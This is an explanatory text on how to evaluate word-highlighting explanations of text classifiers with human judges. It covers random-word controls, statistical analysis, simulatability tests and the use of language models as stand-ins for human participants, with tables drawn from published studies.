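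A good explanation can lower people's opinion of a system. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe two studies by Springer and Whittaker of a program that judged the emotional tone of participants' writing and highlighted words. People rated its performance highly at first but lower after using it, when they realised that it added up the weights of single words and ignored the context. It therefore helps to ask separate questions about the prediction, the classifier and the explanation, and to ask them again after people have seen several decisions.

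### Controls for these effects

Judges would give some approval to any highlighted words, and the simplest way to account for this is a random-word control. For some posts, judges see a random set of words with the same size and format as the real explanation, such as {our, dropped, every} for the baseball post. Suppose the random sets average 2.4 points, the classifier's {pitcher, inning, maine} gets 3.6 and the human rationale {pitcher, inning, ball} gets 4.4. The classifier's words then score 1.2 points more than random ones, and the 0.8-point gap between them and the human rationale reflects the judges' dislike of "maine".

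Random sets often consist mostly of words like "the" and "in", so explanations beat them easily. A stricter control draws only from nouns, verbs and adjectives, and might produce {dropped, ball}. An evaluator can also add a condition without any explanation, to measure what explanations contribute. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, two well-known experiments with LIME's explanations lacked such a condition. Participants picked the better of two classifiers and improved a classifier by removing words, but nobody knows how well they would have done without the explanations.

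The sample also needs enough wrong predictions to average their ratings separately from those of right ones. If only 5% of predictions are wrong, a random sample of 40 posts will contain about two, so it makes sense to include more on purpose. Judges can first choose a class themselves, which shows whether they disagree with the prediction before they rate its explanation.

Judges shouldn't know which method or person produced an explanation, and the explanations should appear in a random order for each text. Cesarini et al. and Wang et al. both shuffled their explanations. But shuffling doesn't hide differences in format. If one method always returns three words and another ten, judges soon learn to recognise them, so a comparison of word choice should use sets of equal size.

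Workers may also answer carelessly. Schuff and colleagues inserted three trap sentences in the later part of the task and replaced the one worker who failed all of them.

### Analysing the answers

Suppose 100 people each compare two explanations of a different post, and 60 prefer method A. If people had no preference, the probability of a result at least this far from 50 in either direction would be about 0.057. This is just above the usual limit of 0.05, while 61 choices would give 0.035. The choice of method shouldn't depend on one person's answer. Reporting the range of plausible values for the true preference is more informative, and for 60 out of 100 that range is about 50% to 70%. A study needs nearly 200 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%.

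A result near 50% doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. If 50 out of 100 people choose method A, the true share could be anywhere between 40% and 60%. A 60% share could mean that everyone slightly prefers method A, or that 20% of people always prefer it and the other 80% choose at random. Showing some pairs twice, in a different order, helps to tell these cases apart.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which they aren't if ten people make ten choices each. Someone who likes short explanations will prefer them every time. If the correlation between two choices by the same person is 0.2, the 100 choices are worth about

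100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36

independent ones, and the p-value for a 60% preference rises from 0.057 to about 0.23.

Repeated texts have the same effect. Ventura and colleagues' survey collected 4,320 judgements, but they covered only 40 explanations. If two judgements of the same explanation had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be about as precise as one from 193 explanations judged once each. More participants would have added little precision, but more texts would have helped considerably.

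A mixed model takes both kinds of repetition into account. In its simplest form, it splits each rating into four parts:

rating = effect of the method + effect of the rater + effect of the text + remainder

Suppose Ann gives method A 4 points and method B 5 points, while Ben, who is stricter, gives them 1 and 2. Both rate B one point higher. But if Ann had rated only A and Ben only B, A would have scored 4 and B 2, and A would wrongly seem better. When each person rates several methods on several texts, a statistical model can estimate how strict each person is and how easy each text is to explain, and remove these effects from the comparison. It can also account for some people liking a method more than others do.

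Schuff and colleagues used a version of this model that treats ratings as ordered categories, because the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. Their model also allowed for curved relationships. Otherwise, they might have missed that ratings rise and then fall as words get longer.

Wang and colleagues compared methods with paired t-tests, which use the difference between two methods' ratings to cancel out how strict each rater is. They lowered the significance limit from 0.05 to 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, because running several tests makes a chance finding more likely. If the tests treated all 250 pairs of ratings for two methods as independent, they overstated the evidence, because the pairs come from only five people and 50 texts. Averaging each method's five ratings for a text before testing would account for the repeated texts, but the result would still apply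 mainly to these five people.

Every such study should also report how well the judges agreed. Kappa works for choices, and a version of Krippendorff's alpha works for ratings because it treats 4 and 5 as closer than 1 and 5. Low agreement means something different here than it does for marked words, because two people can disagree about whether an explanation satisfies them and both be right. If judges give different answers when they see the same explanation again, the question is probably unclear or they aren't paying attention. If each judge is consistent but they disagree with one another, they want different things from an explanation, and the average may describe none of them.

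## Testing what people can do with the words

People may like an explanation and still be no better at predicting what the classifier will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students rate explanations of film-review classifications from 1 to 7, then predict how the classifier would label an altered version of the same review. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct predictions, so the ratings didn't show which explanations helped. Conversely, in the study by Cesarini and colleagues, anchors helped participants most, but very few of them trusted anchors most.

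Performance tests therefore ask a question that has a right answer, and compare how often people get it right with and without the explanation. The result depends a lot on how hard the question is. Anyone who sees {pitcher, inning, ball} can guess that the classifier chose "baseball", but they can't tell from those words that it also relies on "Maine".

### Guessing the output from highlighted words

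Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowd workers a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess the classifier's output, whether or not that output was correct. The classifier was a small neural network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. Five workers judged each text. The main experiment used 15,300 judgements, which cost three cents each, or about $460 in total.

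The workers could read the whole text, so when the classifier was right, they could often guess its output without using the highlights. Nguyen therefore included many texts that the classifier had got wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, combining the results for 10 and 20 words:

| Highlighted words | Reviews, classifier right | Reviews, classifier wrong | Posts, classifier right | Posts, classifier wrong |
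|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.9 | 44.5 | 65.8 | 52.0 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 82.3 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 88.5 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 68.4 |
| Word omission | 90.7 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| Gradient | 88.7 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 76.8 |

On the newsgroup posts, word omission beat random highlights by 9 points when the classifier was right and by 20 points when it was wrong. Testing only correct decisions would have missed much of the benefit.

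The quality of the words affected how often people guessed correctly. When Nguyen replaced two of the gradient method's ten words with random ones, correct guesses on film reviews fell from 86% to 80%. Replacing eight lowered them to 65%.

Nguyen also checked whether deletion tests predict these results. One test measured the share of words that had to be deleted, in order of weight, before the class changed. Another averaged the drop in probability over the first ten deletions. For film reviews, the average drop ranked the methods in nearly the same order as the human guesses did. For individual explanations, the link was much weaker. The correlation between the drop in probability and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on film reviews, depending on the type of decision. For one group of newsgroup posts it was −0.16, meaning that larger drops tended to go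 with fewer correct guesses. Deletion tests can help to choose a method, but they are a poor guide to whether people will understand a particular explanation.

Some of the failures show why. The classifier misclassified one film review as positive, and the highlighted words included "quentin", "clint", "hair" and "unhappy". It had learned to associate the two names with favourable reviews, but most workers guessed "negative". It also confidently classified an email from the atheism group as Christianity because of words like "thank", "discussions" and "seminary". Deleting a few of them changed the class, so the explanation was faithful, but the workers still guessed "atheism".

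### Guessing from the words alone

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, hid the rest of the text. Workers saw only the 5 to 40 words with the highest weights, in their original positions, with dots for the missing words. They chose a class or "I don't know", and the majority of five workers decided the result. The texts were 100 film reviews and 100 news items in four classes, all of which a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. The table shows how many of the 100 texts people recognised:

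| Words shown | Reviews: random | Reviews: LIME | Reviews: Integrated Gradients | News: random | News: LIME | News: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 74 | 46 | 33 | 79 |
| 10 | 42 | 28 | 81 | 57 | 61 | 81 |
| 20 | 41 | 47 | 87 | 70 | 69 | 87 |
| 30 | 55 | 48 | 80 | 77 | 82 | 79 |
| 40 | 54 | 44 | 87 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

When people saw 30 words from a news item, they recognised the topic about as well from random words as from words chosen by Integrated Gradients. For news items, the test therefore showed a clear difference between the two methods only with 20 words or fewer. For film reviews, people did far better with words chosen by Integrated Gradients than with random words, even when they saw 40.

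LIME's poor results are hard to reconcile with Nguyen's, where it did far better than random words. Lu and colleagues used a software library's default settings for LIME and don't report the number of altered copies. On film reviews, LIME's top 40 words overlapped with those of each of the six other methods by 28% to 30%. Such similar overlaps with such different methods suggest that LIME's ranking was close to random, perhaps because it used too few copies. Lu and colleagues also point out that LIME did best on published tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but those results come from a separate experiment, so they don't show that the same explanations did well on those tests and poorly on this one.

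More words sometimes made people's guesses worse. With Integrated Gradients, 28 of the 100 film reviews were recognisable from a shorter list but not from some longer one. For one negative review, people gave the right answer with 5 and 10 words but not with 20 or more, probably because the longer lists included words like "well". Some of these reversals must be noise, since each result depends on only five people.

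Another 400 workers judged texts that the classifier had got wrong. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the true label, which doesn't suit a test of explanations. If the classifier mistakes a negative review for a positive one, a good explanation should make people guess "positive", but that answer would count as wrong.

### What a correct guess leaves open

People are good at guessing the predicted class when the words are typical of it, whether or not the classifier used those words. A program that highlighted the words closest in meaning to the predicted class would pick {pitcher, inning, ball} for the baseball post and get a perfect score.

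An explanation can also reveal the predicted class to people who are asked to guess it. Hase and Bansal note that LIME's standard display includes the predicted probability, which makes guessing the class trivial. A plain set of words can reveal it too. If a review contains both "great" and "dull" and only "great" is highlighted, the reader knows the classifier predicted positive. With SEDC, even an empty result can reveal the class, because the method usually finds no set of words when the classifier predicts a default class such as "not baseball".

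This is less of a problem if the test is only meant to check that readers can connect the words with the decision. A wrong guess then shows that the set, however faithful, needs further explanation, such as a note that the classifier associates "quentin" with good reviews.

### Picking the better of two classifiers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested a more practical use. One classifier had learned to tell Christianity from atheism using newsgroup posts, including email headers and authors' names. For the other, the researchers had removed many such words from the training data by hand. The usual accuracy test favoured the wrong one:

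| | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on 1,638 web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with six words for each of six posts, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. Each of the four versions of the task had 100 workers. In every version, most workers picked the cleaned classifier. More of them picked it with LIME than with a method that deletes one word at a time. Six posts that all show {pitcher, inning} would teach a reader no more than one, so in some versions a program selected posts whose explanations covered many important words with little repetition. More workers picked the cleaned classifier in those versions too.

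In a follow-up, workers marked words to remove from the original classifier, without seeing the web pages. Ten people each marked words in ten explanations of ten words, and the researchers retrained a classifier for each person. Five new people then worked on each of these classifiers, and five more on each of the results, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and the workers largely agreed on what to remove. Neither experiment had a condition without explanations. The experiment on choosing a classifier can be compared with chance, which is 50%, but the follow-up has no such baseline.

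In an experiment with photographs, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing explanations of its decisions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

In all of these experiments, the bad classifier relied on something that looks wrong at a glance. Even in a simple case, an explanation won't always show such an obvious flaw. Suppose a developer repairs the baseball classifier by deleting "maine" from its formula. The top three words for the first post change from {pitcher, inning, maine} to {pitcher, inning, ball}, and most readers would prefer the repaired version. But if the display shows the first removal set that SEDC finds, the faulty classifier gets {pitcher, inning} and the repaired one gets only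 {pitcher}. A reader could easily prefer the faulty one because it seems to have more evidence.

### Three tasks with the same nine methods

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, found that the choice is much harder when the worse classifier has no such glaring fault. They compared nine methods, including two that chose words or phrases at random, on Amazon reviews and on abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics. Each method supplied up to three words or phrases as evidence. There were three tasks:

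- *Choose a classifier.* People saw the evidence from a good and a worse network that had put a text in the same class, and chose the more reasonable network. For reviews, the worse network had stopped training early. For abstracts, it had trained on only one narrow topic in each subject.
- *Guess the class.* People saw only the evidence for a confident prediction.
- *Correct an uncertain prediction.* People saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and evidence for and against it, but not the text. They had to guess the true class.

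A correct answer scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if not. Wrong answers scored −1 or −0.5, and having no preference, where the task allowed it, scored 0. Each task used 100 texts from each collection, half of them misclassified. The table shows the average scores of four methods:

| Method | Choose: reviews | Choose: abstracts | Guess: reviews | Guess: abstracts | Correct: reviews | Correct: abstracts |
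|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Grad-CAM-Text and relevance propagation use the network's internals. LIME's words were excellent for helping workers guess the predicted class, even when the prediction was wrong, but they were no better than random words for choosing between the networks that classified reviews. None of the methods worked on that task, and the workers hardly agreed (kappa of about 0.05). The worse network still classified reviews fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81 compared with 0.90 for the better one, so the two probably used many of the same words.

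For abstracts, relevance propagation scored 0.24 when both networks were right, but about 0 when both were wrong. Evidence for a wrong prediction tends to look odd whichever network it comes from. People also responded to things unrelated to the networks' quality. They preferred longer explanations, and some marked down phrases that ran across the end of a sentence.

In the correction task, people mostly accepted the prediction. With random words, the average score for reviews was 0.53 when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong. LIME's scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and −0.45. Both methods would have looked helpful in a study that included only correct predictions.

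### Predicting the classifier on new texts

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a text they haven't seen explained. Researchers call this simulatability. Testing it is stricter than asking people to guess a decision from words, because they see an explanation for one text and must predict the decision on another.

Suppose someone changes "pitcher" to "catcher" in the baseball post. The score falls to 0.6, and the class stays the same. If they also change "Maine" to "Texas", the score falls to −0.4, and the class is no longer "baseball". A reader who has seen {pitcher, inning, ball} would not expect the state's name to matter, but a reader who has seen the removal set {pitcher, maine} would. Asking people to predict the effect of such edits can expose an omission that makes no difference when they guess the class.

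Hase and Bansal ran two tests of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label and the classifier's prediction, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

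Four rules made the comparison fair. In the forward test, people never had to predict the classifier's output on examples they had seen explained, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. Everyone first made predictions without explanations. The classifier was right on half the examples, so always guessing the true label would match its output only half the time. And people had to answer every question, because otherwise a method could score well by helping with only a few easy cases.

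The 32 students took 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers about film-review sentences or census records. Without explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on the census data. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% margins of error:

| Explanation | Text | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
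| A similar example from the training data | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Step-by-step edits that change the class | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

None of the methods had a clear effect for text, but they could still be useful, since LIME's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. Halving that margin would take about four times as much data. The gain on census data is also less certain than it looks, because Hase and Bansal ran 20 overlapping comparisons and found two significant results, when chance alone would produce one on average.

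One example shows why a correct explanation may not help. The classifier called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The altered version began "A teary film", and the classifier called it negative. The anchor didn't apply to this version because "bittersweet" was gone. After people had seen an explanation, only 7 of 13 answers about this sentence were right. A removal set would suit the question better, although it covers only deleting "bittersweet", not replacing it with "teary".

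The choice of test texts affects which explanations look useful. If every alteration changes only "our" or "the", people will predict the classifier's decisions well without any explanation. A fair test needs some changes that reverse the decision and some that don't, chosen without looking at the explanations. Hase and Bansal made the two kinds equally common.

Such a test comes closest to measuring understanding, but it is expensive because it needs people who will learn a task, two rounds of answers from each person and enough different texts. Hase and Bansal tested trained students in person at $15 an hour and collected only about 200 answers for each method and type of data. The students also had to remember what they had learned from the examples, and some said this was difficult, so a low score can reflect poor memory as well as a poor explanation.

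### Single words, sentences and written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) scaled up the test by replacing the people with a language model, GPT-5-mini. It tested answers to questions about a passage rather than classification. Three open language models each answered 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, with and without an explanation of that first answer.

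Some explanations came from a perturbation method that found the most influential sentence or word in the passage. The answering models wrote others themselves, either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning beforehand. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
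| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words did not help the judge. For Llama, a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points, so the method's choice of sentence mattered.

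It is less clear that the judge learned anything about the models. According to the method description, the judge saw the original input, but the printed prompts contain only the questions and the first answer, without the passage. If the judge didn't have the passage, a sentence quoted from it could help by revealing some of the facts. In one example, the judge without an explanation guessed that an office was founded in 1890, although the passage was about the 13th century. Llama's reasoning also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points, three quarters of its benefit for Llama itself, so most of what it conveyed was about the questions rather than Llama.

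Adding an influential word to the sentence roughly halved the benefit for Llama, even though the judge had lost no information. The gains also depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the sentence added only 3.9 points instead of 16.9, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. The weak result for single words gives reason to doubt word-set explanations, but a classifier has only a few possible outputs, so words that can't predict a free-text answer may still help to predict a class.

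### Language models in place of participants

Simulated participants were in use before chatbots. *Why Should I Trust You?* used a simple rule that marked a prediction as suspicious if its explanation contained a planted noise word, then chose the classifier with fewer suspicious predictions. Unlike this rule, people sometimes overlook a planted word.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, instead trained a model to answer the participants' question from the same information they would see. If the model can't learn to do this, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. When the trained models did significantly better with one type of explanation than with another, people showed a similar gap. The researchers use these models to decide which explanations are worth testing on people, but warn against treating a model's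 accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

Sun measures the utility of explanations in a similar way, by adding the top words to the input of a model that learns to predict the classifier's output. The choice of words can leak the label, as the review with "great" and "dull" shows, although Sun argues that words from the input can't do so because they contain no new information. The model also receives the explanation of the decision it has to predict, which Hase and Bansal's forward test rules out. A trained model may detect such clues more reliably than a person.

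Large language models need no training for the task, and *ConSim* (2025) used them to compare explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people. The paper cites earlier evidence that conclusions from studies with such models tend to correlate with those from human studies, but it doesn't treat the models as a replacement for people.

A direct comparison from January 2026 was less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, with and without its written explanation of the original answer. Language models did a similar task with explanations from GPT-4 and two other models:

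| | Average gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| People | 2 points |
| Stronger language model | about 15 points |
| Weaker language model | about 31 points |

People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which may be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some were right at first but changed their minds because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

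On the questions that people answered, the language model gave the same answer as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. A study that relied only on the models would have greatly overstated how much the explanations help people.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, also found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions, and the models' answers then differed notably from people's. Telling a model to play a certain type of person doesn't reliably fix this, since *UnexpectedParrots* (2026)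 cites a study in which the same description produced different response patterns in different models.

Newer models won't necessarily be better substitutes for human readers, because they may need explanations less. In Hong and Roth's January study, the stronger model gained less from explanations because it could already predict many answers without them.

### Checking a substitute before relying on it

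Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer a statistical test for whether a language model can take the place of a human annotator. The test repeatedly draws three people's answers to each item, replaces one of them with the model's answer and compares the agreement within the two groups. The model passes if

agreement with the model + 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people) > agreement among people

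by more than chance would explain. If people's agreement is 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, the margin is 0.06, so agreement in the mixed group has to be reliably above 0.34.

In November 2026, Omar and colleagues reported results for 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Results varied widely by task, with every model passing on one collection and none passing on four others. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when people's agreement is at least 0.2, because even random answers can pass when people hardly agree.

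Applying this test to word-set explanations means having at least three people answer each of about 100 questions before using a model for the rest. The texts should include some that the classifier got wrong, and some should come with random words or no explanation. Passing the test shows that a model's answers fit in with people's, but checking whether explanations help the model as much as they help people requires a separate comparison. For example, if real explanations raise people's accuracy from 62% to 66% and the model's from 80% to 95%, the model can't be used to estimate how much explanations help readers, though it may still be useful for discarding explanations that help nobody.

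A second model and a different wording are also worth trying, since changing either affected the results in the studies above. If the ranking of two explanation methods depends on which model is used to judge them, only a test with people can determine which method is better.
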